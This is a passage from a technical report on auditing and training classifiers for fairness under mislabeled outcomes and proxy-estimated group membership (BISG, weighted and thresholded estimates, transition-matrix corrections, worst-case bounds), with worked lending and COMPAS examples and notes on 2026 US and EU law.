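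The bounds also show which labels to check. The worst case for group B comes from qualified people whom the labelers marked "unqualified" and the classifier rejected. In B, 440 people have that label and were rejected, and 40 of them are actually qualified. An expert who relabeled 100 of these 440 people at random would find about 9 who are qualified, which implies between 15 and 65 in the whole group. That range alone would reduce the largest possible disparity from 0.32 to 0.14.

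A developer can sometimes act without narrowing the range. For example, Liu and colleagues' method can find an algorithm that is better whatever the missing outcomes are.

If the classifier passes the test, the developer should report how much label error the result can withstand. Suppose only B's labels are in doubt and the only errors are missed positives. The number of missed positives that could push the gap up to a chosen tolerance is

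recorded positives × tolerance / (recorded true positive rate − tolerance).

For group B and a tolerance of 0.05, this is 300 × 0.05/0.75 = 20. The report would then state that the classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels, and that B's true disadvantage cannot exceed 5 points unless labelers missed more than 20 of its qualified people. Someone who knows how the labelers worked can judge whether 20 is plausible. If the report gave only a "pass", that person would not have this number and may take the result as evidence about true outcomes.

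*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) reports noncompliance in this way, though its uncertainty comes from unmeasured factors that distort the estimated effect, not from wrong labels. In its example, the legal threshold is a disparity of 0.05. The lower end of the estimated range stays above the threshold at every strength of distortion tested, and is about 0.21 at the strongest.

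A developer can also leave room for error when setting the constraint. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* shows that when a model fills in missing labels, the true disparity stays within a limit if the observed disparity and the error from the filled-in labels are each at most half that limit. The paper notes that a developer cannot check the second condition, because it depends on the missing labels.

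### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

At α = 0.12, the probability that COMPAS scores a random white reoffender higher than a random white non-reoffender could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.84, which would make COMPAS a good predictor. This range is too wide to be of much use to a court. Fogliato and colleagues call the worst cases overly conservative because hidden offenders never all received the same rating in their simulations.

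Their reply is that an analyst who has good reason to believe something about the errors can add it and get a narrower range. For the 296 hidden white offenders, the effect on the gap in false negative rates is large:

| Assumption about hidden offenders | White false negative rate | Gap with Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% to 60.0% | 8.5 to 32.0 points |
| COMPAS rated them high risk no more often than caught offenders | 47.7% to 60.0% | 19.7 to 32.0 points |
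| COMPAS rated them high risk exactly as often as caught offenders | 47.7% | 19.7 points |

The last row is the case of random errors, in which missed positives leave the true positive rate unchanged. It also fixes the false positive rate for white defendants, at 16.3%. (The formula for this rate in the appendix to *The Fragility of Fairness* has p₁₀ where p₁₁ belongs and would give 17.4%.)

Fogliato and colleagues also estimated from the COMPAS data what share of white reoffenders the police had missed, assuming the errors were random. One standard estimator gave 12% to 18%, depending on the model, and another gave 54% or 55%. Both require further assumptions about how well the features predict reoffending, and the researchers think those assumptions are unlikely to hold.

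Outside evidence can be a firmer basis for choosing α. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (2023) combines police data with a survey of crime victims to account for unreported crimes, and finds that the chance of arrest is much lower than police records alone suggest. This estimate helps to set a plausible α but cannot be used directly as α, because it is for each crime and α counts people. If every offense carried an independent 20% chance of arrest, the police would catch 67% of people who committed five. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) instead models the relationship between the recorded and true outcomes explicitly, so critics can at least see the assumptions and dispute them.

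Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can make a sensitivity analysis dangerously misleading. They advise starting with as few assumptions as possible and adding others afterward. In the COMPAS table, the data and the choice of α alone guarantee a gap of at least 8.5 points, while the other 11 points of the final estimate depend on assumptions about people the police never caught.

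## Measuring disparity when group membership is only estimated

Every correction described so far compares groups, so the developer has to know which group each person belongs to. Lenders often lack this information, and so do other organizations. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) explains that health plans lack race and ethnicity data for most of their members, because collecting it is expensive and people fear discrimination. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of job applicants who hide their gender when most people in the field are of the opposite sex.

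The usual substitute for true group membership is a proxy group. We assume for now that all recorded labels are correct, to separate errors in the proxy from errors in the labels.

### What the law allows in late 2026

In the United States, Regulation B forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions listed in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*. A lender may ask in order to test itself for discrimination if it tells applicants why it is asking and that they don't have to answer. Other exceptions cover mortgages and some small-business loans. Mortgage lenders must ask, and if an applicant declines to answer, CFPB rules require the lender to record the person's ethnicity, race and sex based on appearance or surname where possible.

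In 2026 the CFPB removed one reason for lenders to look for disparities. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarizes an April 22 rule that deletes the "effects test" from Regulation B and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), by GAO, Congress's auditor, gives the effective date as July 21. Lenders are still generally banned from asking applicants about their group membership. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29.

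European law has moved toward allowing organizations to collect data on group membership. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates its entry into force to July 27. Organizations that develop or use AI systems may now, in exceptional cases, process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems could do this. Organizations must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a does not mention proxy groups, but evidence that a proxy mismeasures disparity would presumably help a developer argue that other data is not enough.

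### How BISG estimates a person's group

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding combines an applicant's surname and address with census figures. Suppose 60% of the people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. The applicant's neighborhood is home to 1 in every 10,000 members of A nationwide and 4 in every 10,000 members of B. The calculation has three steps:

1. Start with the probabilities for the surname, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.
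2. Multiply each by the share of that group who live in the neighborhood. This gives 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for A and 0.4 × 0.0004 = 0.00016 for B.
3. Divide each result by their total, 0.00022. The applicant has a 27% chance of belonging to A and a 73% chance of belonging to B.

In symbols, for a surname s and a neighborhood n,

P(B | s, n) = P(B | s) × P(n | B) / [P(A | s) × P(n | A) + P(B | s) × P(n | B)].

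This calculation uses Bayes' rule and assumes that, among members of the same group, surname is unrelated to where people live. If members of B with this surname were only half as likely as other members of B to live in the neighborhood, the applicant's chance of belonging to B would be 57% instead of 73%. The estimate can also be wrong because the census describes residents rather than loan applicants. If the neighborhood's members of A were twice as likely as its members of B to apply for this loan, the correct figure would again be 57%.

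Even a correct probability leaves the individual's group uncertain. If an auditor assigns everyone with a 73% chance of belonging to group B to that group, the auditor will misclassify 27% of them. Kallus and colleagues report that BISG classifies people more accurately than surname or address alone, but never perfectly.

The CFPB used this method of estimating race in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with the auto lender Ally Bank. Researchers later compared estimated race with applicants' recorded race in mortgage data and found that the estimates tended to exaggerate disparities.

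### How proxy errors distort a gap

Suppose a lender accepts all 500 of group A's strong files but only 300 of group B's, chosen at random. The acceptance rates are 0.5 and 0.3, a gap of 0.2. The true positive rates are 400/500 = 0.8 and 240/500 = 0.48, a gap of 0.32.

An auditor who doesn't know anyone's group uses a proxy that classifies 85% of each group correctly. Proxy group A then contains 850 members of A and 150 of B, and proxy group B contains the reverse. If the errors are unrelated to the lender's decisions, the measured acceptance rates are

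0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.47 for proxy group A, and

0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.33 for proxy group B.

The measured gap is 0.14, or 0.7 times the true gap. If the errors are also unrelated to whether people are qualified, the measured gap in true positive rates is smaller by the same factor, 0.22 instead of 0.32. In general, the factor is 1 minus the share of people in proxy group A who actually belong to B, minus the share of people in proxy group B who actually belong to A.

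The distortion is worse for a small minority. If B made up a tenth of the applicants and the proxy still classified 85% of each group correctly, 61% of proxy group B would belong to A. The factor would be 0.37, and a true gap of 0.2 would appear as 0.07.

An auditor who knew that the errors were unrelated to decisions could divide the measured disparity by the factor. But BISG relies on addresses, and neighborhoods differ in income, which affects who gets a loan. In the table, the lender and the 15% error rate stay the same, and only the people the proxy misclassifies change.

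| Relation between proxy errors and decisions | Accepted, of the 150 misclassified members of A | Accepted, of the 150 misclassified members of B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 45 | 0.14 |
| Misclassified A mostly rejected, misclassified B mostly accepted | 30 | 90 | 0.32 |
| Misclassified A mostly accepted, misclassified B mostly rejected | 120 | 20 | 0 |
| The same, more strongly | 140 | 10 | −0.06 |

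An auditor might expect the second row if A is the richer group, because members of A who live in B's neighborhoods tend to be poorer than the rest of A, and members of B who live in A's neighborhoods tend to be richer than the rest of B. The last two rows could arise where well-paid members of A have moved into neighborhoods that are mostly B. The true gap is 0.2 in every row, so an auditor can't tell from a proxy's accuracy even whether it overstates or understates the gap.

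### Thresholds or weights

An auditor can estimate each group's acceptance rate from membership probabilities in two ways. A thresholded estimate assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it exceeds a cutoff, such as 0.5 or 0.8, and leaves everyone else out. A weighted estimate counts each person partly in both groups. An applicant with a 73% chance of belonging to B counts as 0.73 of a person in B and 0.27 in A. A group's acceptance rate is then the total weight of its accepted applicants divided by its total weight.

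Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out in *Fairness Under Unawareness* when each estimate goes wrong. In their simplest example, a rich neighborhood has 70 members of A and 30 of B, and a poor one has 30 of A and 70 of B. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighborhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 points. With a cutoff of 0.5, the thresholded estimate assigns everyone in the rich neighborhood to A and everyone in the poor one to B, so the measured gap is 100 points.

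The error in a group's thresholded acceptance rate is

w × (rate for outsiders − rate for identified members) − m × (rate for missed members − rate for identified members).

Here w is the share of the proxy group who are outsiders, people not in the real group, and m is the share of the real group whom the proxy misses. The formula shortens Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3.3, which splits the same quantity into three terms. In the example, w and m are both 0.3 for group A. The outsiders and the identified members all got loans, so the first part is zero. The missed members live in the poor neighborhood and got no loans, so the error is −0.3 × (0 − 1) = 0.3, which raises A's measured rate from 70% to 100%. The same calculation lowers B's from 30% to 0%.

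The weighted estimate is correct here. Group A's rate is (100 × 0.7)/100 = 70% and B's is 30%. It works because the lender treats people in the same neighborhood alike. When the lender doesn't, the error in the weighted gap is

−(average over all people of P(A | z) × P(B | z) × d(z)) / (P(A) × P(B)),

where z is the information the proxy uses and d(z) is A's acceptance rate minus B's among people who share it. Chen and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 expresses the same error as a covariance, taking the proxy's probabilities to be correct.

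Three lending policies show how the two estimates can differ. The second comes from another of Chen and colleagues' examples. Its lender approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich neighborhood, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poor one. In the third, the lender from the running example approves 50% of A and 30% of B in both neighborhoods, each of which is 85% one group.

| Lending policy | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
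|---|---|---|---|
| Treats neighbors alike | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Favors B among neighbors | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Favors A among neighbors | 20 points | 14 points | 10 points |

In the third row, weighting does worse than thresholding because it mixes the groups twice, once in each neighborhood's acceptance rate and again in the weights, so the estimated gap shrinks to 0.7 × 0.7 of its true size. This is a serious weakness in an audit for discrimination, because the weighted estimate is too low when a lender rejects members of B while accepting their otherwise similar neighbors from A, which is the behavior the auditor hopes to catch.

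Chen and colleagues tested both estimates on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. The public data omit names, so they used the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract as the proxy. Weighting underestimated the gaps in acceptance rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants. Thresholding overestimated them, mainly because it underestimated the acceptance rates of Black and Hispanic applicants.

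In the mortgage data, classifying only the applicants whose group was fairly certain made the overestimate larger. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%, and the Black and Hispanic applicants who remained were those in the most segregated tracts, where acceptance rates were lower. Chen and colleagues don't recommend a low cutoff either, because its error was smaller only because two opposite errors happened to offset each other.

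The true gap in the mortgage data lay between the two estimates, but an auditor can't assume this will always happen. In the table, both estimates are too high in the second row and both are too low in the third. Elzayn and colleagues worked out conditions under which the true gap does lie between two such estimates.

An auditor of an algorithm can also predict group membership from everything the algorithm uses, as well as from surname and address. People with identical information then get identical decisions, so d(z) is zero and the weighted acceptance rates are correct. This requires data that link all those inputs to race, which a census does not provide. It also isn't enough for equal opportunity, because weighted true positive rates can still be wrong if people with identical information differ by group in how likely they are to be qualified.

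### What two separate datasets can show

An audit by proxy combines two datasets. The lender's data include decisions, repayments, surnames and addresses, but not race. The census data include race, surnames and addresses, but not loans. Nothing links a person's record in one dataset to their record in the other. Kallus and colleagues prove that two such datasets, however large, cannot determine the disparity except under unrealistically strong conditions. They regard any single estimate as spurious and instead calculate every disparity that fits the data.

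Counting is enough to find the range for acceptance rates. When the lender favored B among neighbors, it approved 73 of the 100 people in the rich neighborhood, 70 of whom belong to A. At most 70 of the approved people can be from A. At least 43 must be, because only 30 people there belong to B. In general, among people with the same proxy information z,

max(0, P(Ŷ = 1 | z) + P(A | z) − 1) ≤ P(Ŷ = 1 and A | z) ≤ min(P(Ŷ = 1 | z), P(A | z)).

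In the poor neighborhood, the lender approved 27 people, of whom between 0 and 27 belong to A. Across both neighborhoods, it approved between 43 and 97 of A's 100 members, and the rest of its 100 approvals went to B. The gap is therefore between −14 and 94 points. This range includes the true gap of 10 points, both estimates, and gaps in B's favor.

The range narrows when the proxy information predicts a person's group or the decision more accurately. If the lender approves everyone in one neighborhood and nobody in the other, the upper and lower limits meet and the gap must be 40 points. In case studies of mortgage lending and dosing of the blood thinner warfarin, Kallus and colleagues found that stronger proxies for race or for the outcome could give narrower ranges.

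True positive rates are harder to bound, because the auditor doesn't know how many qualified people each group has. Suppose the proxy for the lender that accepts 50% of A and 30% of B is again a neighborhood that is 85% one group. The data allow any gap in acceptance rates from −0.16 to 0.44 (the true gap is 0.2) and any gap in true positive rates from −0.38 to 0.76 (the true gap is 0.32). An auditor whose proxy is right about 85% of people therefore can't tell, without further assumptions, which group the lender favors.

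Assumptions can narrow the range, as they did with hidden offenders. Suppose an auditor of the lender that favored B among neighbors has good reason to believe that neighbors' acceptance rates differ by no more than 10 points between groups. The overall gap must then lie between 10 and 27 points, rather than between −14 and 94. Kallus and colleagues provide algorithms that narrow the range by assuming that acceptance rates change smoothly with the proxy information. If the range excludes zero without any such assumption, the auditor has strong evidence of a disparity, because no pattern of proxy errors is consistent with a gap of zero.

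### Calibrating with several weak proxies

An auditor who knew how often the proxy misclassified each group could work backward to the true gap. In *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) try to learn these error rates from the proxies, without knowing anyone's true group.

They first show how misleading a raw proxy can be. They predicted race from last names in the COMPAS data and measured the disparities of several models. Some models had a measured disparity of 0.02 and a true one above 0.10. Measured with the proxy, random forest models also appeared fairer than decision trees by demographic parity and equalized odds, when the reverse was true. With two groups of equal size and random errors, a proxy's accuracy would have to be as low as 60% to shrink a true disparity of 0.10 to a measured 0.02.

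The correction relies on a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that the proxy puts members of each real group in each proxy group:

| | Proxy group A | Proxy group B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Group B | 0.15 | 0.85 |

In the running example with random errors, the lender accepts 470 people from proxy group A and 330 from proxy group B. If it really accepted a members of A and b members of B, then

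0.85a + 0.15b = 470 and 0.15a + 0.85b = 330.

The solution is a = 500 and b = 300, so the true acceptance rates are 0.5 and 0.3. Theorem 4.1 extends this solution to any number of groups by inverting the matrix.

Zhu and colleagues use separate matrices for accepted and rejected people, so proxy errors can depend on the decision. In the case where the measured gap grew to 0.32, the proxy misclassified 30 of the 500 accepted members of A and 90 of the 300 accepted members of B. The equations become 0.94a + 0.3b = 560 and 0.06a + 0.7b = 240, and the solution is again a = 500 and b = 300.

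To estimate the matrix, the auditor classifies everyone with three proxies and counts how often they agree. Suppose all three are right about 85% of the people in each group and make their errors independently. Among the 800 accepted applicants, all three proxies would choose A for about 308, two would for 180, one would for 126 and none would for 186. The expected share with any given set of answers g₁, g₂ and g₃ is

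Σ P(G = g | accepted) × T(g, g₁) × T(g, g₂) × T(g, g₃),

where the sum is over the real groups g, and T(g, g₁) is the probability that a proxy puts an accepted member of g in group g₁. There are three unknowns: the share of accepted people who belong to A and the two error rates. The four counts have a known total, so they provide three independent equations. Two proxies would provide only two, which is too few.

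The proxies must be informative, meaning that the matrix has an inverse and that members of a group are more likely than others to be classified as belonging to it. Otherwise, the counts would fit equally well with the group names swapped. The equation also requires all three proxies to have the same error rates and to make their errors independently of one another among accepted people in the same group.

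Independence is hard to achieve. Three models that all rely on neighborhood will misclassify the same people. In the extreme case, they agree about everyone, and the equation gives each an error rate of zero. The calibrated gap would then stay at 0.14, and the auditor might take the models' agreement as proof of their accuracy. A surname model and an address model may be less closely related, but a third independent source of information is hard to find.

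Zhu and colleagues argue that weak proxies are preferable because they reveal less about individuals. On COMPAS, their method improved on the uncorrected measurements even with proxies that were right only 68.85% of the time. But weak proxies make the result less precise, since with two equal groups, correcting for this level of accuracy multiplies both the measured gap and its sampling error by about 2.7. Combining weak proxies also reduces the privacy gain, because a majority vote of three independent proxies with this accuracy would be right about 77% of the time.

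Asking a sample of people which group they belong to is a more direct way to estimate the transition matrix. Lenders may be able to do this under the self-test exception in Regulation B. The sample should include both accepted and rejected applicants, because the proxy's errors may differ between them. But answering is voluntary, and if the proxy misclassifies people who decline more often than people who answer, the estimated error rates will be too low.

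## Training under constraints on proxy groups

A developer who doesn't know people's groups can still train a classifier under a fairness constraint by using proxy groups instead. Whether this reduces the true disparity depends on the proxy's errors, and methods differ mainly in the information they require about those errors. As before, we assume that all recorded labels are correct.

### Treating the proxy as the true group

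In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) tried the simplest approach, which is to enforce the constraint on the proxy groups and hope that the true groups benefit. Their argument for it is geometric and treats a classifier's parameters as a point in space. They assume that the points satisfying the constraint for the true groups form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points), that the points satisfying it for the proxy groups do too, and that the loss rises equally fast in every direction. Training under the proxy constraint then moves the classifier to the nearest point that satisfies it, and this move never takes the classifier further from any point that satisfies both constraints.

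That is weaker than it sounds. If no point satisfies both constraints, the argument doesn't apply, and Gupta and colleagues warn that fairness and accuracy can both get worse. Even when the sets overlap, a classifier can move closer to the overlap and become less fair. Suppose it has two parameters, u and v, the true constraint is v ≤ 0, and the proxy constraint is v ≥ u. A classifier at (1, 0) already satisfies the true constraint. The nearest point that satisfies the proxy constraint is (0.5, 0.5), which is closer to the overlap but violates the true constraint. (Gupta and colleagues say that a classifier in this position would still satisfy the true constraint, but their lemma doesn't imply it.)

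The experiments adjusted a finished classifier's scores separately for each proxy group. Most tests used "accurate coverage," which requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group as the labels mark positive. The table shows the average error on test data, in percentage points, always measured on the true groups.

| True groups | Proxy groups | Measure | No adjustment | Adjusted by proxy | Adjusted by true group |
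|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business size | Number of photos | Coverage | 9.28 | 6.63 | 0.31 |
| 500 content providers | 100 size bands | Coverage | 16.11 | 13.94 | 6.31 |
| 16 regions | Chain business or not | Coverage | 4.49 | 4.14 | 2.57 |
| Race, Adult data | Gender | Coverage | 3.73 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| Gender, Adult data | Race | Coverage | 2.82 | 1.47 | 0.48 |
| Race, Adult data | Gender | Equal opportunity | 8.66 | 8.53 | 4.71 |
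| Gender, Adult data | Race | Equal opportunity | 6.04 | 5.58 | 0.43 |

The proxies always reduced the coverage error, though usually by much less than the true groups did. Surprisingly, gender improved coverage by race almost as much as race itself did. This may be because the original classifier accepted too few people of every race, so almost any correction would have helped.

The proxies barely helped with equal opportunity. As a control, Gupta and colleagues also adjusted the scores of the same proxy groups purely for accuracy. This lowered the two equal opportunity errors to 8.14 and 5.40, slightly below the errors after the fairness adjustment, so the small gains in the last two rows are not evidence that the constraint worked. The researchers suspect that equal opportunity is more fragile because it depends on how the labels are distributed within each true group.

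Adjusting a classifier separately for many small groups can fail on new data. Adjusting a recommendation classifier for each of 35 countries and regions reduced the coverage error to zero on the training data but raised it from 21.85 to 24.14 on the test data. The adjustment used the true groups, so a perfect proxy would have given the same result.

### Why the most likely group is a poor substitute

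*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) warns that a developer who has membership probabilities will generally fail to achieve fairness by assigning everyone to their most likely group and making decisions independent of that assignment. The paper studies models that predict a number, such as a grade, under demographic parity. In its illustration, predictions corrected using each person's estimated group kept the gap that an unconstrained model had.

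This can happen with a classifier. Suppose a lender has four kinds of applicants, 500 of each, and accepts everyone of two kinds and rejects the rest.

| Chance of belonging to A | Most likely group | Decision | Accepted members of A | Accepted members of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | A | Accept | 475 | 25 |
| 55% | A | Reject | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | B | Accept | 225 | 275 |
| 5% | B | Reject | 0 | 0 |

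The lender accepts exactly half of the people whose most likely group is A and half of those whose most likely group is B. But it accepts 700 of the 1,000 people who actually belong to A and 300 of the 1,000 who belong to B. Assigning each person to their most likely group hides this gap because it treats a 55% chance of membership like a 95% chance, and the lender's decisions depend on the difference. Using the probabilities as weights would reveal the gap, because the lender treats people with the same probability alike.

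### Tightening the tolerance

*Noise-tolerant fair classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) shows that if the proxy's errors are random within each group, the developer only has to choose a smaller fairness tolerance.

Let α be the share of proxy group A who really belong to B, and β the share of proxy group B who really belong to A. Random errors multiply the gap by 1 − α − β, as shown in the previous section. A developer can correct for this by setting a tighter tolerance, since the true gap is within τ exactly when the proxy gap is within τ(1 − α − β). For the proxy that classifies 85% of each group correctly, the factor is 0.7, so a developer who wants a true gap of at most 0.10 must enforce a proxy gap of at most 0.07. The same rule holds for equal opportunity if α and β are measured only among qualified people.

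A tolerance of zero stays zero after rescaling. With random errors and unlimited data, a developer who insists on exact equality can therefore substitute the proxy without adjusting the tolerance. With limited data, these errors still matter, because measuring a gap of 0.07 as reliably as a gap of 0.10 takes about twice as many people.

Mistakes in the estimated error rates have a modest effect. Suppose a developer wants a true gap of at most 0.10 and believes that the factor is 0.8, so they enforce a proxy gap of 0.08. If the factor is actually 0.7, the true gap can reach 0.114. Lamy and colleagues found the same in data on whether law graduates passed the bar exam. They changed the recorded race of 20% of one group, and their method still came close to the result with correct groups as long as the estimate of that 20% was reasonably accurate.

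They also tested the method on COMPAS after changing the recorded race of a random 15% of people, as a data publisher might do to protect privacy. The true violation of demographic parity roughly matched the chosen tolerance when the tolerance was rescaled, and was well above it otherwise. Trying to restore each person's correct race before training reduced accuracy much more than rescaling did. The errors in both tests were random by design, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show whether a proxy such as BISG makes errors of this kind.

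### Solving for the true rates during training

Rescaling works for differences in rates between two groups. Celis, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, handle any number of groups and also constrain ratios, such as the American rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. A ratio can be a stricter test. If a lender accepts 1% of one group and nobody from the other, the difference is one percentage point, but the ratio is zero.

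Celis and colleagues' method puts a calculation like Zhu and colleagues' calibration inside the constraint. For every classifier considered during training, it inverts the proxy's transition matrix to estimate the true groups' rates, then compares those estimates. It estimates the numerator and denominator of each rate separately, so it can constrain measures whose denominator changes with the classifier, such as the false discovery rate, which is the share of accepted people who are truly negative.

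Celis and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the resulting classifier very probably has no more training loss than the best truly fair one and comes close to the required ratio. But the amount of data needed can be enormous. Suppose the proxy is 85% accurate, accepted applicants from the group with fewer acceptances make up a tenth of all applicants, the classifier is linear with nine features, and a shortfall of 0.15 in the ratio is acceptable. The theorem then gives a probability above zero only with more than 400 billion records. The proof supports the method in principle, but a developer has to rely on tests.

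In their tests, Celis and colleagues changed the recorded group of 30% of one group and 10% of the other. These are the averages over 50 runs for gender in the Adult data:

| Method | Accuracy | Lower acceptance rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Constraint on the proxy groups, uncorrected | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Lamy and colleagues, tolerance 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Lamy and colleagues, tolerance 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
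| Celis and colleagues, target ratio 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Celis and colleagues, target ratio 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The new method has the best combination of accuracy and equality here, but rejecting everyone in the Adult data is also 76% accurate. For COMPAS with three racial groups, the method raised the lowest ratio from 0.66 to 0.91, but accuracy fell from 67% to 55%. Giving everyone the more common label would be about 53% accurate. Celis and colleagues say they measured fairness on a noisy version of the test data. If the group labels contained errors, the true disparities were probably larger, since random errors pull the groups' rates together.

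### Thresholds for proxy groups

The corrections above assume that, within each true group, the proxy's errors are unrelated to the classifier's decisions. Setting a separate threshold for each proxy group can break this assumption, because the decision then depends directly on the person's proxy group.

The lender accepts 80% of A's qualified people and 48% of B's, and the proxy is right about 85% of each group, with random errors. Before any adjustment, the true positive rates are 0.752 in proxy group A and 0.528 in proxy group B. To equalize them, the developer rejects a random 30% of the people in proxy group A whom the lender would have accepted.

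| Qualified people | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Members of A in proxy group A | 80% | 56% |
| Members of A in proxy group B | 80% | 80% |
| Members of B in proxy group A | 48% | 34% |
| Members of B in proxy group B | 48% | 48% |

The proxy gap is now zero, but the true positive rates are 0.60 for A and 0.46 for B, a gap of 0.14. A misclassified member of A now has a better chance of a loan than a correctly classified one, so the errors are now related to the decisions. Solving for the true rates wouldn't reveal the gap, because equal rates in the proxy groups always produce equal estimates for the true groups.

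Adjusting the thresholds still reduced the disparity, from 0.32 to 0.14. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern studied this kind of adjustment in 2020. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022) report in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* that the 2020 work gave conditions under which the adjustment reduces the true disparity in error rates, such as proxy errors that are unrelated to people's other features. Celis and colleagues note that the analysis also assumes correct group membership for future applicants. In the example, using correct group membership for future applicants would still leave a disparity of 0.08, because the developer chose the size of the adjustment using the proxy.

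Using the proxy only during training, as Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach allows, is safer, but it doesn't help if the classifier's features include the information used to build the proxy. BISG's errors depend on where people live, so the decisions of a classifier that uses addresses, or anything closely related to them, can correlate with those errors even if the proxy is not an input.

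### Preparing for the worst case

If the errors might be related to decisions, a developer can require the constraint to hold no matter which people are assigned to the wrong group. Serena Wang and colleagues proposed two such methods in 2020, both described in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023). One trains the classifier to meet the constraint even under the worst assignment of people to groups within a set distance of the proxy groups. The other gives people partial membership in several groups, then trains under a constraint meant to be strict enough to protect the true groups.

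This protection can severely restrict the classifier. Suppose a developer knows only that the proxy correctly classifies 850 of the 1,000 people in each group. If the classifier accepts 500 people from each proxy group, the proxy groups have equal acceptance rates. But all 150 misclassified members of A could be among the accepted and all 150 misclassified members of B among the rejected. The classifier would then accept 650 people from A and 350 from B, a gap of 0.3. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 whatever the errors, it would have to accept either at most 100 of the 2,000 applicants or at least 1,900. Knowing more about the errors rules out some possible assignments of people to groups and makes the constraint less severe.

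Tests found similar losses of accuracy. In Celis and colleagues' comparison on Adult, the method with partial membership was 70% accurate for gender, which is less accurate than rejecting everyone. Ghosh and colleagues found poor accuracy for both methods on all four datasets. Celis and colleagues add that the theoretical guarantee covers only the average behavior of a randomized classifier and doesn't apply to the practical version of the algorithm.

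### Building a proxy for the task

BISG is designed to predict each person's group as accurately as possible, but a training constraint requires a proxy that gives the right group totals for every classifier the developer might choose. Diana and colleagues show how an organization that has group data can train such a proxy and pass it to developers who lack that data.

The proxy gives each person a number p(x), based on features x, that acts as a weight for membership in group A. For demographic parity, these weights must add up to the right number of members of A among the people whom each possible classifier would accept. For a constraint on error rates, they must do so among the people whom each classifier would get wrong. In symbols, for every classifier h under consideration,

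average of [p(x) if h is wrong about the person, otherwise 0] / average of p(x) ≈ true error rate of h in group A.

Multiaccuracy means being right on average over each of many specified sets of people. Suppose the error rate estimated with the proxy is within 0.01 of the true error rate for every classifier and group. Then if a classifier's estimated error rates are equal across groups, its true error rates differ by at most 0.02.

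Such a proxy may be useless for identifying any individual's group. In the running example, strong files and weak files are each half from A and half from B. If a lender sees only whether a file is strong or weak, a proxy that gives everyone a weight of 0.5 produces the right acceptance rates for both groups under every rule. By contrast, the proxy based on the most likely group fails in the example with four kinds of applicant because it counts 500 accepted members of A when there are 700.

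As in an audit, the true probability of belonging to A, given the features, is always a valid proxy for demographic parity, but it can fail for error rates if group and outcome are related among people with the same features. Diana and colleagues therefore train the proxy on people whose groups and outcomes are both known. Their algorithm repeatedly searches for the classifier whose error rates by group the proxy estimates least accurately, then adjusts the proxy to estimate them better while keeping its predictions of group close to the truth.

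Experiments tested linear proxies on census survey data from New York State, with six prediction tasks and three ways to define the groups (race, sex and age). A separate program then used the proxies to train classifiers under a constraint of equal error rates. When the task was to predict whether income exceeded $50,000, the proxy for age gave almost the same results as the true groups. For race, the disparity and the overall error rate were slightly higher with the proxy, by about 0.003 and 0.01 respectively. For sex, the smallest achievable disparity was about 0.007 larger than with the true groups.

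On some tasks the proxy failed, and the finished classifier violated the constraint. Each failure was detectable during the proxy's training, before any developer had used it. An ordinary linear regression that predicted group membership as a number also often worked well, usually better than a model that assigned each person to one group. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the probabilities.

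### Using a small sample of true groups

Some organizations know the true group of a few people, for example from a voluntary survey, and have only BISG probabilities for the rest. In *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) use the small sample to estimate how the proxy's errors relate to the classifier's decisions.

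The method combines the weighted estimate of the disparity with a regression estimate, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to the decisions against the probability of belonging to A. With only two neighborhoods, the slope is the difference between their acceptance rates divided by the difference between their residents' probabilities of belonging to A.

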